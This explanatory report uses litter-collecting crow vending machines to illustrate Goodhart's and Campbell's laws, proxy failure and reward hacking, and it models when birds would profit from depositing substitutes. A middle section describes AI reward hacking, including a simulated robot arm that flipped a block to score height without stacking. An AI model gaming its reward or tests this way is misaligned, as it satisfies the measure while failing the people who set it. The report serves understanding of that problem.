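# The crow vending machine: how agents exploit the measures that reward them

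## The crow vending machine and the terms it illustrates

A crow vending machine is a feeder that gives a bird food in exchange for an object. The bird drops the object into a hole or slot, a sensor registers it, and a motor releases a peanut or a few pellets. The writer and hacker Joshua Klein made the idea famous with his TED talk *A thought experiment on the intelligence of crows* (2008). Klein's machine took coins. His earlier project page at New York University, *The Crow Vending Machine*, proposed it as a way of working with a thriving urban species instead of trying to eradicate it, and he ended the talk by suggesting that crows might also pick up garbage after stadium events. Hobbyists and students have since built machines that take litter. According to Slate's *Bird experts doubt crows could be used to clean up cigarette butts* (2017), there is little evidence that Klein's own machine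 ever worked as promised.

A bird can earn food from the machine without making the ground any cleaner. People and AI systems exploit flawed rewards in much the same way.

### How a bird learns to use the machine

The training relies on operant conditioning, the kind of learning that the psychologist B. F. Skinner studied in rats and pigeons. In operant conditioning, the consequences of a behaviour change how often an animal repeats it. If food follows, the behaviour becomes more frequent, which psychologists call positive reinforcement. If the food stops, the animal typically tries a wider range of things for a while and then gives up. A trainer can build a complicated act out of simple ones by rewarding rough approximations first and closer ones later, a technique known as shaping. Timing matters because a late reward may strengthen the wrong behaviour. *Bird Initiated Rubbish Disposal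 System (BIRDS)* (Nipper, DiSalvo and colleagues, 2024) describes a litter feeder built at the University of Central Florida. Its primary goal was prompt feeding, and its image processor had five seconds to produce a result. Food strengthens whatever the bird did just before it arrived, even if the trainer meant to reward something else, so a bird that is fed after dropping a twig learns to drop twigs.

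Klein's machine shapes the behaviour in four stages, which his open-source project, The CrowBox, still uses. In the first stage, coins and peanuts lie around the machine's base, and crows come to eat and get used to it. Zuckerman (2008), in *TED2008 very smart crows*, also reported this stage from the conference. In the second stage, a crow finds peanuts on the feeder tray whenever it lands there. In the third, the tray holds only coins. A crow looking for food sweeps the coins aside with its beak, some fall down the slot, and a peanut comes out. In the last stage, the tray is empty, and the crow has to find a coin on the ground and bring it to the machine.

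Other builders have used the same method with different objects. Chasey's *Vending Machine for Birds*, a hobby project in the Netherlands, has bottle caps and cigarette butts on the platform, where birds knock them into the hole by accident. Chasey allows seven to ten weeks before the birds have to fetch anything from beyond the platform.

### The true goal, the proxy and the parts of a dispenser

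In this report, the machine is the dispenser, the designer is whoever sets the reward, and the agent is the bird, or any person or AI model whose behaviour a reward is meant to shape. The true goal is what the designer wants, such as less litter on the ground. The proxy is the measurable stand-in that earns the reward, such as the number of objects in the box. With Klein's coins, the proxy was close to the true goal, since a coin in the box was more or less what the designer wanted. Litter is harder because the designer wants it gone from the ground, and the box can only detect what is put into it.

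How far the proxy drifts from the goal depends on the sensor, the payout rule, the supply of the rewarded thing, and the agent.

The sensor is whatever turns events into a measurement. On the CrowBox it responds to flat, round objects that roll in and conduct electricity, so The CrowBox lists washers alongside coins as things the machine will take. Chasey's version shines infrared light into a chute and registers whatever passes through, which once included an apple. Another time, peanuts bounced out of a full food cup into the deposit chute and released more peanuts without a bird's involvement. The Florida machine is more selective. A falling object breaks a laser beam, a camera photographs it, and image-recognition software looks for a cigarette. If the software finds one, a disk tips the object into storage; if not, the disk tips it back out. A substitute is an object that the sensor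 accepts although it does nothing for the true goal, and the false-accept rate is the share of substitutes that earn a reward. For twigs in an infrared chute, that rate is presumably close to 100 percent. The camera should lower it, but it requires a small computer, and the power draw ruled out running the machine on batteries for a week.

The payout rule turns the measurement into reward. Klein's rule was one peanut per coin. The motor in Chasey's machine shakes the food hopper until a second sensor detects a falling nut, which in practice releases one or two nuts per deposit. The CrowBox opens a window over the food for about 15 seconds, so the amount a bird gets depends partly on how fast it grabs. In all three, a large object brings no more food than a small one.

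Supply means where the rewarded objects come from, and whether the agent can get or make more of them. In early 2025 Chasey reported that, apart from the apple, the birds deposited only caps and butts that Chasey had left out for them. Each deposit counted, although none of them took litter off a street. That was fine for training, but the count alone would not distinguish these deposits from litter the birds had collected. Scarcity matters too, because a bird that can't find more of the rewarded object has more reason to try something else. *Rewarding crows for picking up litter*, from Macmillan Learning's teaching blog for psychologists, casts doubt on whether crows could now find enough dropped coins to cover the cost of the peanuts.

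Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely an agent or a training process searches for higher reward. Klein said in his TED talk that a squirrel facing the empty tray comes back perhaps half a dozen times and then loses interest, while a crow pokes and pecks at the machine until something works. The scheme depends on that persistence and on crows copying one another, since Klein expected visiting birds to learn by watching and to teach their young. Crows could also learn a shortcut from one another in this way.

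Another design, a hypothetical one, weighs the deposits and dispenses food in proportion to their weight. The CrowBox project lists ten machines of this general kind, including its own, but mentions none that works by weight, and there seems to be no record of anyone building one. Weighing has some advantage over counting, which treats a bottle cap and a crushed can as equal amounts of litter. But a crow could also get food by depositing pebbles, because the scale measures only mass.

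### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

An economist, a psychologist and a management scholar each published a version of the general idea in the mid-1970s. The economist was Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England. Around 1970 the Bank's researchers had found a stable statistical relation between the stock of money, incomes and interest rates, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending. The relation broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that banks then competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. Such loans increase the measured money stock without financing any spending. Similar relations were failing in other countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

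Goodhart made this point as a joke in a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, *Problems of monetary management*. Goodhart's law, in its familiar wording, is that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". An encyclopedia entry written in Goodhart's own voice, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), calls the line a throwaway based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The entry adds that authorities want to show they met the targets they set, and may ignore manipulation when they notice it. The designer of a measure therefore does not always act in the interest of the true goal. The version most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about examinations in 1997. *Goodhart’s Law*, by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, gives it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to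 be a good measure". This version is catchier and stronger than Goodhart's, which describes only a tendency.

The psychologist Donald Campbell set out Campbell's law in the 1976 paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*. It holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was President Nixon's crackdown on crime, after which police under-recorded crimes or filed them in less serious categories. He also argued that once test scores become the aim of teaching, they measure what pupils know less accurately and the teaching gets worse. Goodhart's formulation does not cover the harm to teaching, because it concerns only the breakdown of a statistical relation.

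Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, published in the Academy of Management Journal in 1975, is about rewards in organisations. Kerr observes that animals and people find out which activities earn rewards and then do them, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward publications. One cause Kerr lists is a fascination with "objective" criteria, which would explain the appeal of a scale. Kerr's cases differ from Goodhart's in a way that matters for the dispenser. Goodhart described a relationship that held until people tried to use it for control, whereas Kerr's A and B may never have been closely related.

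### Reward hacking

*Goodhart's law and machine learning* (2023), which Goodhart wrote with Hennessy, models how a statistical prediction goes wrong when the people it concerns can alter their own data at a cost. AI researchers usually worry instead that the system itself will exploit the measure. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A suite of software tests might serve as the sensor, and a numerical score replaces the peanut as the reward.

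Reward hacking means that an AI system gets high reward in a way its designers did not intend. It is also called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and was much easier than stacking. Krakovna and colleagues also note that a weaker learning algorithm might never find such a trick, so an error in the reward can matter more as the algorithm improves.

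Papers differ slightly in how they use these terms. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, define reward hacking much as Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates exploits that a model learns during training from "deployment-time" gaming, in which a model already in use exploits flaws in the task it is given. This distinction has no real counterpart in the crow's case, because a bird keeps learning for as long as it visits the dispenser.

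The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses r* for the true objective and r̃ for the proxy reward, and counts a reward as misspecified whenever r̃ fails to preserve the order in which r* ranks outcomes. Suppose that every object dropped in the hole earns one peanut. A bottle cap then has r* = 1 and r̃ = 1, while a twig has r* = 0 and r̃ = 1, so the proxy does not reflect the designer's preference for caps. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. The one-peanut rule fails that test, because a bird that switches from ten caps a day to four caps and twenty twigs raises the proxy from 10 to 24 and cuts the true reward from 10 to 4.

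A bird that keeps bringing its ten caps and adds twenty twigs is a milder case. It removes as much litter as before, so nothing has gone wrong by the strict definition, but the designer now gives out thirty peanuts instead of ten for the same result. The broader term "proxy failure" covers both birds, because it applies whenever pushing the proxy up fails to improve the true goal or makes it worse.

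### McDonald's case for the crow

Patrick McDonald's *Alternative Thought Experiments for AI Safety* (2022), an essay for the student group Harvard College Effective Altruism, directly connects litter-collecting birds with AI. McDonald is mainly concerned with how AI safety is taught. The subject is usually introduced with the paperclip maximizer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2003. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent robot with the goal of making paper clips. In Quanta Magazine's summary, *Artificial intelligence will do what we ask. That’s a problem* (2020), the robot ends up turning the whole world into a paper clip factory. The story assumes that something can be highly intelligent without human-like sentience or a common-sense grasp of what people value. McDonald doesn't challenge Bostrom's reasoning, but objects to how the example comes across to newcomers, who often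 don't share that assumption. They expect intelligence to bring morality with it, so they hear a story about a machine that turned evil, and they blame the machine instead of the people who set its goal. Experts tell the story more carefully. A reference entry on the Alignment Forum, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, specifies an AI designed "competently and without malice".

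Crows are less likely to mislead in this way. McDonald's example is six rooks that the French theme park Puy du Fou trained to put rubbish in a box for a treat. The rooks sometimes put in pieces of wood instead. Few people would credit a rook with human ideas about tidiness, or think it wicked for delivering wood. The staff wanted the rubbish gone, but they set the treat as a reward for putting something in the box, and the birds did that. McDonald concludes that people must define the problem so that both the result and the way the birds achieve it reflect human values.

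To get from there to dangerous machines, McDonald explicitly adds the orthogonality thesis, stated as the claim that moral sense and intelligence are "uncorrelated". Bostrom's own version is a claim about possibility, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If the thesis holds, a much more capable agent working on a much larger problem could show the same mismatch, with proportionally worse results. The rooks are evidence that a clever animal can satisfy a reward and miss its purpose, but they can't establish the thesis, because someone who expects greater intelligence to bring better values can accept that evidence too.

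McDonald's explanation of the wood also seems too narrow. The essay attributes the birds' behavior to a crow having no clear idea of what counts as trash. That may be true, but a rook that could tell wood from wrappers would still do better to bring wood if it was nearer and earned the same treat. Teaching the birds to recognize rubbish would help only if they were confused about it. Otherwise, the staff would have to change what the box rewards.

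## What birds did with real machines

McDonald's rooks were real birds, and the story about the wood comes from press coverage of Puy du Fou in August 2018. Only a few people have ever given birds a litter dispenser. Most of the evidence is newspaper stories and the builders' logs and videos, plus one master's thesis. Some accounts come from people who watched the birds every day, while others passed through two or three newsrooms.

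### The rooks at Puy du Fou

Christophe Gaborit, the park's head of falconry, hand-reared the six rooks, according to The Irish Times' *French theme park calls in the crows to pick up cigarette butts*. Crows in the falconry show already picked up roses and took them to a "princess" in a castle, and MPR News' *French theme park asks* (2018) describes the litter collecting as an offshoot of that trick. Popular Science's *We trained crows to pick up garbage, but can we teach ourselves?* traces the idea to an accident in which a crow in the show brought the princess a piece of trash instead of a rose.

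Gaborit started with two rooks and a box, according to Langley's *These Clever Birds Will Work for Food* (2018). When a bird put a piece of litter in the slot, Gaborit pulled a board to uncover a snack, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A French Theme Park Taught Crows To Pick Up Trash*. In an AFP report, published by The Local as *Rubbish-collecting crows a star attraction at French theme park* (2018), Gaborit holds the box and hands out the food for each piece. Gaborit therefore served as the sensor, and he could see what the bird had in its beak.

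The Smithsonian article mentions the wood in one sentence, describing it as an attempt to trick Gaborit and crediting the story to Mindy Weisberger of Live Science. Gaborit's remarks in the AFP report and in the blog post quoted by The Irish Times are about people's duty to deal with their litter and the rook's bad reputation. Most readers therefore got the story second or third hand, with no count of the birds or deposits involved. It is also unclear from the story whether Gaborit gave the birds food for the wood, so they may have found a substitute that worked or only tried one.

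Some rooks also tried to steal litter from other rooks and collect the reward themselves, according to The Local. This doesn't directly harm the park, because the litter still ends up in the box and earns one piece of food, but it could discourage the rook that found the litter.

The park's president, Nicolas de Villiers, told AFP that the grounds were already tidy and that the birds were there to set visitors an example. The rooks worked for about an hour, four times a week. A falconer kept watch, partly to make sure that people didn't throw garbage on the ground just to see a bird pick it up.

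### Klein's crows

Klein's crows were captive too, although The New York Times Magazine first reported otherwise. Its Year in Ideas issue of 14 December 2008 said that Klein had begun testing the machine at the Binghamton Zoo that June. The crows had supposedly learned to use it and, after a month, were searching the ground for loose change.

The paper took this back on 12 April 2009 in an editors' note, which HuffPost reprinted. Klein had never been at the zoo, and the zoo had no crows on display that June. He had worked with captive crows in a Brooklyn apartment. A Binghamton professor had helped him try the machine twice in Ithaca, without success. Experts on corvids, the crow family, thought the machine was unlikely to work as intended. Neither the reporter nor the fact-checker had called the zoo. The editors added that they would not have published the article if they had known all this.

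Klein replied three days later in *Correction* (Klein, 2009). He blamed an intern at the paper for confusing Brooklyn with Binghamton and so reporting a planned zoo test as one that had taken place. He maintained that he had proven the entire training process with the captive crows, and that the trial in the wild tested whether crows would approach the box. He also objected that the experts had been enthusiastic when he dealt with them earlier.

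Both sides agree that no zoo crow ever used the machine and that Klein worked with captive birds in Brooklyn. They disagree about who caused the mistake and how to describe the outdoor trials. Neither says how many Brooklyn crows there were, how long they took to learn or how many coins they delivered, so Klein's word is the only evidence that the captive birds succeeded.

Corvid Research's *A scientist's thoughts on The Crow Box*, a blog post by a crow researcher, faults Klein for giving the impression that zoo and wild crows had used the machine successfully, but takes it as given that the Brooklyn birds did. Its explanation for the difference is that a keeper can motivate a captive bird with food, treats or affection, while a wild crow can skip the search for coins and just look for food.

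### Magpies in Gothenburg

A few wild birds have nevertheless learned to make this trade. In *Training wild birds to trade litter for food*, Hans Forsberg, who works on industrial uses of AI, describes how he taught the magpies in his garden on the outskirts of Gothenburg, Sweden, to exchange bottle caps for food. The project ran on and off for several years. According to Bored Panda, any slight change to the rig caused difficulties, and the adult magpies were more cautious than the young ones.

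Forsberg's machine checks each deposit with a 3D-printed metal detector. He notes that caps were relatively easy to classify this way, whereas cigarette butts, sweet wrappers or slugs would need a camera and image-recognition software. The machine should reject a twig or a pebble, but it might accept other bits of metal.

Forsberg describes no cheating. He ran the experiments by remote control and logged them on video, so his account is more reliable than a newspaper's, but he gives no totals. In *Vending Machine for Birds*, Chasey says Forsberg was the first person he knew of whose birds brought objects on their own.

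Tomas Morsing and his son Olof, also from Gothenburg, built a larger machine in early 2021. They expected the magpies in their neighbourhood to cheat with sticks and stones, so they built a mechanism to sort litter from natural debris. According to the agency text that accompanies Dailymotion's *Swedish father and son duo build functional recycling machine operated by MAGPIES*, the magpies never cheated. Tomas Morsing said the trained birds had left only real litter in more than 5,000 interactions.

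The figure of 5,000 came to mean different things as the story spread. Tomas Morsing spoke of 5,000 interactions, and of five to 30 pieces of litter a day for 300 days. The Independent's *Father and son duo build recycling machine operated by magpies* reported that 5,000 magpies had approached the machine. The New Statesman (2022) said the birds had deposited more than 5,000 items of litter. The Dailymotion text also gives a total of between 1,500 and 9,000 pieces, which is exactly the daily range multiplied by 300 days rather than a separate count. If every interaction was a deposit, the average would be about 17 a day, which is within the Morsings' range. All of these figures come from the builders.

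The result is still interesting because the researchers were looking for cheating. One explanation is that the magpies had learned with litter scattered over the platform and had no experience of a stick producing seeds. As long as litter was easy to find, they had little reason to experiment. The sorter may also have been running, in which case a stick would have earned them nothing. That could explain why magpies would give up on sticks after trying them, but these magpies never tried one.

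### Pigeons and jackdaws on a Dutch balcony

Chasey keeps a machine on a balcony and has posted about 150 log entries on the project. Hackaday's *This Vending Machine Is for the Birds* (2023) explains that a motion detector switches the machine's sensors on when something warm comes near, and that they stay on for about 24 seconds after the last movement. Debris that blows in while no bird is around should therefore release nothing.

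The first visitors were mostly pigeons. An early prototype had a button that released a peanut, and Chasey (2025) recalls in *3 years ago* that the pigeons figured it out in a few minutes. They soon learned to get food by dropping objects that Chasey had provided into the hole, but they never worked out that they could bring their own.

Chasey topped up the half-empty hopper with small, dry cat food, which mixed with the peanuts. The jackdaws loved the cat food and began to visit regularly, but the pigeons preferred peanuts. The pigeons found that when the machine gave them cat food, they could drop it in the hole and perhaps get a peanut. Chasey went back to filling the hopper with peanuts.

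This is the clearest case of a bird gaming a dispenser. The sensor registered a piece of cat food just as it would a bottle cap, so the machine dispensed food in return for its own food. The pigeon deposited no litter and gave up only food it did not want. Chasey saw the behaviour himself, but he did not say how often it happened or how many pigeons did it.

During the same period, when the feeder held shelled nuts and served pigeons, peanuts bounced into the deposit chute and released more peanuts, so Chasey moved the chute away from the food opening. In December 2025 he wanted to bring them closer together again, because a bird that sees a nut appear next to the chute is more likely to associate the chute with food. That would also make it easier for nuts to bounce in, so he changed the design to keep them inside the enclosure.

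The jackdaws went further than the pigeons. Chasey (2024) reports in *Working in reverse* that some of them scattered litter at first, taking caps and cigarette butts off the training platform and leaving them in the planters on the balcony railing. The pigeons had done something similar while they were learning.

By August 2024 Chasey had videos of jackdaws using the machine more or less as intended. One landed with a cap already in its beak. Another took a cigarette butt from a cup near the platform and dropped it into the machine. A third had to drop in three caps because the first two didn't trigger the sensor, so a dispenser can also fail to reward the right behavior. *Jackdaws have a long memory* reports that when Chasey put the machine back out after a month away, jackdaws were dropping in caps within 30 minutes.

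In February 2025, a jackdaw dropped a piece of apple in the hole and got a peanut. Chasey often leaves fruit scraps on the balcony, and the jackdaws had been eating them for a couple of years. In *Apples for Peanuts?*, Chasey (2025) found it interesting that the bird traded one food for another, and worried that the birds might realise they could deposit pretty much anything. When a reader asked about stones that day, he said he had not had that problem yet. One exchange doesn't establish a habit, but there is video of it, and nobody has produced video of the rooks' use of wood.

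The operation was small, with a record of 14 deposits in a single day, up from 11 (Chasey 2025, *New Daily Record and Odd Behavior*). Two weeks later, a new jackdaw that had watched the others for some time pushed in a scrap of plastic. *New Learner* (Chasey 2025) notes that Chasey had put the scrap on the platform to make things easier. In the last stage of his training plan, which he labels the goal, he supplies neither food nor objects. The birds had not reached that stage by early 2025.

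Magpies were harder to train. They stayed on the rim of the platform, where they were unlikely to knock anything into the hole by accident. Chasey tried to lure them off the rim in late 2025 but failed. In March 2026, after a break of about six months, he reported that he had sent his machine to the Dutch designer of a larger one, the Crowbuddy.

### The Vienna study

*Treats for trash* (Wastl, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, appears to be the first scientific study of wild birds at a litter dispenser. Wastl set out to train wild carrion and hooded crows at Schönbrunn Zoo to use a machine called the Crowbuddy.

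Gijs-Peter Kuijpers designed the Crowbuddy to reward birds for artificial objects, such as bottle caps, cigarette butts and face masks, but not for natural ones, such as twigs, leaves and stones. A bird drops an object through an opening in the landing platform onto a flap under a camera, and software classifies it. The flap then drops the object into a bin whether or not the bird gets food, so a crow that delivers a twig loses only the twig. The Florida machine tips rejected objects back out. A solar panel and a car battery power the Crowbuddy.

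Wastl placed the machine in an empty, fenced enclosure on a square where many crows gathered. The main observations covered 34 days between October 2022 and March 2023, with two half-hour video recordings each day. In the first phase, Wastl put dog food, insect food and peanuts on the machine and up to about two metres around it for the crows to eat freely. Once they began to eat from the machine itself, Wastl gradually removed the food from around it. Training with litter, by much the same method as Chasey's, would start only when the crows had visited the machine at least five times per observation day for two weeks in a row.

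The crows never reached that stage. They first ate from the machine on the 20th observation day, more than two months after the start, and their visits to it did not increase after that. Wastl counted 132 visits to the machine, 223 to the rest of the enclosure close to it, and 908 to the fence and the strip outside. The crows took food from the machine's landing platform 112 times and from its feeder only eight times, although the feeder held a larger share of the dog food they liked best. Wastl recorded 314 visual inspections of the machine but never saw a crow handle it with its beak.

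Crows visited the machine more often when more of them were near it at the same time, and they approached sooner when there were more crows on the square. Human visitors had the opposite effect. Some crows waited for others to drop food from the platform, so they could eat without approaching the machine. They did not yet have to bring litter, so this was not cheating, but crows would presumably do the same at a working dispenser.

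Wastl offers two main explanations. One is neophobia, the fear of new things, which is strong in corvids even though they explore a lot. The other is conservatism, the tendency to stick with what already works well enough. Crows at a zoo have plenty to eat all year from animal enclosures and visitors' leftovers, so they had little need to take the risk. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It covered one site over one winter, and the birds had no individual markings, so a crow that left and came back counted as a new one.

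Still, the result is some evidence of how much effort a bird will make for food. The crows mostly left the machine alone even though they never had to deposit anything to be fed, and requiring them to find a bottle cap first could only have made the machine less attractive. The study also didn't test the camera on crows, because no bird ever deposited anything, so it is unknown how often a crow could have passed off a twig as litter.

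### Are peanuts worth the work?

Researchers who know crows had similar doubts well before the Vienna results. Corvid Research's *Butts for nuts*, written while a Swedish litter scheme was in the news, argues that crows are smart enough to learn the task but hard to keep motivated. In the researcher's experience, the appeal of unlimited peanuts "wanes drastically over time". A more attractive food might help, but it would cost more, and the case for using crows rests largely on their being cheap.

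According to the same post, nobody had yet succeeded with the final stage of CrowBox training, in which the birds fetch coins. The post also reports that Crowded Cities, a Dutch startup that proposed a cigarette-butt machine in 2017, had shelved the idea by December 2018, citing a lack of resources and uncertainty about the effects on crows and the environment. Cigarette butts contain nicotine, and the post calls for research into how repeatedly handling them would affect the birds.

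If one accepts the Morsings' figures, the strongest evidence against this pessimism comes from Gothenburg, where their magpies apparently kept coming for 300 days. *Other Bird Litter-for-Food Projects* (Chasey, 2022), a list that Chasey later updated, mentions a French builder, Christophe Vieren, who filmed a magpie picking up a flattened can a few metres from his device and depositing it. A French startup, Birds For Change, has put machines in several parks. Wastl classes the reports from Birds For Change and similar projects as anecdotal, and found that success with wild birds was rare. The Corvid Research post allows that an occasional tinkerer may succeed, but claims that nobody has turned a few willing birds into a useful cleaning service.

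### Corvid Cleaning and the crows of Södertälje

The scheme in the news was Corvid Cleaning, a startup that Christian Günther-Hanssen hoped to bring to the city of Södertälje, near Stockholm. He estimated that it could cut the cost of collecting litter by at least 75 percent, according to the New Statesman. To save that much, crows would have to do most of the collecting, day after day.

Much of the press reported the plan as a working service. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Swedish Company Recruits Crows to Catch Cigarette Butts*, following The Guardian, described wild birds picking up butts from the city's streets and squares and getting a little food for each one. But in Scandinavian Mind's *Swedish cleaning startup Corvid Cleaning trains wild crows to get cigarette bumps*, the pilot with the city was still only planned, and Günther-Hanssen said that nobody had ever tested whether the work could be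 dangerous for the birds. He had not intended the project to get so much coverage at that stage. The company's website claimed a successful test with wild birds, but the test was small and did not amount to a city service.

Corvid Cleaning filed for bankruptcy in October 2025, according to Popular Science's *No, crows aren't cleaning up cigarette butts in Sweden*. The reason is unclear. A few weeks later the story went viral again, with posts claiming the crows were already at work in Södertälje, though the city runs no such programme. The posts kept coming back in 2026, as Daily Tribune's *Corvid cleaning in Sweden finally a reality* (2026) describes, and social media users wished for similar machines in their own cities.

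In 2024, an academic assessment in the Emerging Economies Cases Journal credited the scheme with the "potential to revolutionize urban litter management", but also raised concerns about the crows' health. Readers can easily mistake praise for a machine's potential for evidence that it has worked with birds. They had made the same mistake about Klein, whose zoo crows existed only in published accounts.

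### Folklore about cheating crows

Stories about birds cheating have spread with even less evidence. A reader's comment under Boing Boing's *Hans Forsberg is training local magpies to trade trash for food* describes a scheme that worked well until the crows realised they could get more rewards by tearing litter into smaller pieces. The comment names no place, machine or witness. The trick is plausible, because it would work on a machine that gives a reward for each object, but none of the builders reports seeing it.

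*Butts for nuts* speculates that birds might cheat by stealing food from the birds doing the work, or by taking litter from its source before anyone has thrown it away. The researcher isn't sure how likely either is. The attempted thefts at Puy du Fou resemble the first, although those rooks were trying to steal litter, not food. There seems to be no record of a bird doing the second at a dispenser.

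The only documented cases of gaming are Chasey's pigeons, which used cat food, one jackdaw, which used a piece of apple, and, on weaker evidence, the rooks, which used wood and stolen litter. Far more often, birds failed to take part, or took part only with objects that someone had laid out for them, so there is little basis for judging how well any of these machines would resist a determined bird. A crow has no reason to look for something easier to deposit than litter until it has learned that deposits bring food and wants the food enough to keep coming, and most of the birds never reached that point.

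## Objects that pass for the real thing

Once a crow has learned that deposits bring food, it can also learn what else the machine accepts. Whether it then switches from litter to something easier depends on how often the sensor accepts the easier object and how much time the bird spends on each kind of object.

### A dispenser that pays by weight

The hypothetical machine that rewards deposits by weight is the simplest example, because its scale accepts any object. Suppose it releases one peanut for every 5 g of deposits, and the designer wants it to clear cigarette butts. Baz, El-Sayed and colleagues (2025) weighed the remains of four brands for *Field and laboratory assessment of larvicidal activity of tobacco plants*, which studied butts as a mosquito poison. Used filters weighed between 0.13 and 0.16 g each, and butts with unburnt tobacco about 0.3 g. *The environmental and health impacts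 of tobacco agriculture, cigarette manufacture and consumption* assumes 0.17 g per filter in its estimate of worldwide waste. A round figure of 0.2 g per butt therefore seems fair.

At that weight, a crow has to deliver 25 butts for one peanut. If it needs 60 seconds to find, carry and drop each butt, earning the peanut takes 25 minutes. A 5 g pebble lying beside the machine earns the same peanut in perhaps 5 seconds, which is 300 times as fast. These times are assumptions, but the pebble would still be much faster if each butt took only 10 seconds, because 25 butts would take more than four minutes.

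The timing of the food also favours pebbles. A crow gets a peanut as soon as it drops a pebble, but gets nothing for its first 24 butts. Since it is hard to learn from late rewards, a crow might never learn to bring butts to this machine, though it could learn to bring pebbles in an afternoon.

A crow could easily carry the pebble. In *Wild Carrion Crows Choose Walnuts Based on Visual and Weight Cues*, Hamano, Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) offered wild crows in Japan pairs of walnuts that looked alike. They had emptied one nut in each pair and glued it shut. The full nuts averaged about 10 g, twice the weight of the pebble. The crows showed no clear preference in their first touch, but they carried off the full nut in 60 of 80 trials. They also switched nuts more often when the first one they touched was empty. The crows were not marked, so a few birds may account for many of the trials.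 They were also choosing food, and might not learn to choose stones in the same way. But crows evidently can tell a heavy object from a light one of the same size, and a machine that gives out food by weight would reward them for doing so.

### When a substitute pays better

The better dispensers reject some of what birds bring. For these machines, let p_g be the chance that the sensor accepts a piece of genuine litter, and c_g the time the bird spends on each piece. Let p_s and c_s be the same quantities for a substitute, so that p_s is the false-accept rate. If every accepted object earns one peanut, litter brings in p_g/c_g peanuts per second on average, and substitutes bring in p_s/c_s. Substitution pays when

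p_s/c_s > p_g/c_g

or, rearranged, when p_s > p_g × (c_s/c_g).

Suppose the sensor accepts 95 percent of litter, and the bird needs 60 seconds to deliver a piece of litter but only 5 to deliver a pebble. In an hour, the bird can deliver 60 pieces of litter and earn 57 peanuts, or drop in 720 pebbles. The pebbles earn it 36 peanuts if the sensor accepts 5 percent of them, and 72 if it accepts 10 percent. Pebbles earn more than litter when the sensor accepts more than about 7.9 percent of them (0.95 × 5/60). A sensor that rejects nine pebbles out of ten therefore still favors pebbles, because the bird can drop in 12 of them in the time it takes to deliver one piece of litter.

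If the rewards differ, each side of the inequality has to be multiplied by its reward. On the machine that rewards by weight, a pebble earns as much as 25 butts, which lowers the threshold to one in 300. A second sensor added to catch pebbles would need to stop more than 299 out of every 300.

The threshold also changes with the supply of litter. When someone has scattered litter over the platform, a bird may be able to deposit a piece as quickly as a pebble. The threshold is then 95 percent, so the bird gains nothing from using pebbles unless the sensor accepts them more often than litter. As birds clear the surrounding ground, each remaining piece takes longer to find. At five minutes per piece, the threshold falls to about 1.6 percent. A dispenser could therefore work well in a dirty park and start filling with pebbles once the park was nearly clean, without any change to the machine.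 Testers who laid out litter for the birds would not see this problem.

Whether an object counts as a substitute depends on what the designer wants. When Hackaday covered Crowded Cities' plan for a cigarette-butt machine in 2017, a reader predicted that without a vision system to recognise butts, the machine would collect rocks, acorns and gum wrappers. Rocks and acorns would be substitutes in any litter scheme, but gum wrappers are substitutes only if the designer cares about butts alone. A city that wanted clean streets might be glad to have the wrappers collected too.

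### How closely animals follow the rate of reward

The inequality shows which trade is better, but a bird will make that trade only if it discovers that the substitute works and if it responds to how much food it gets per minute.

An animal can easily discover the flaw when the sensor accepts almost anything. The jackdaw that dropped a piece of apple into Chasey's machine got its peanut on the first recorded try. At a false-accept rate of 10 percent, an animal that tries six pebbles, about as many attempts as Klein's squirrel made, has a 47 percent chance of earning at least one peanut, and one that tries twenty has an 88 percent chance.

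Biologists' standard model of prey choice divides the energy in a food item by the time it takes to handle. An animal should take the item if this rate is at least as high as its long-term average intake rate. According to *Stomach fullness shapes prey choice decisions in crab plovers (Dromas ardeola)*, many tests on birds, mammals and insects support the model. *The Effects of a Competitor on the Foraging Behaviour* describes a classic test by Elner and Hughes, in which shore crabs with unlimited mussels chose sizes close to the predicted optimum. As the best mussels ran out, the crabs accepted worse ones.

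If expected peanuts replace energy, the model gives the same condition for switching to pebbles. It also predicts that the crow would still pick up a butt lying next to the machine, since that brings an almost certain peanut for a few seconds' work. The crow would stop flying off to search for butts, because searching is what makes collecting litter slow. The ground around the machine would stay clean, and a designer who inspected only that area might think the scheme was working.

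Psychologists have a different account, the matching law, which Richard Herrnstein proposed around 60 years ago. It holds that an animal divides its time or responses among options in proportion to the rewards it gets from each. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands* writes this as B_x/(B_x + B_y) = R_x/(R_x + R_y), where B is the rate of behaviour at each option and R is the rate of reward. *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal* lists pigeons, flies, mice, rats, monkeys and humans among the species that show the pattern. Most of this work took place in laboratories, but *The active time model of concurrent choice* cites a study by Houston in which a generalised form of the law fitted the foraging of wild pied wagtails.

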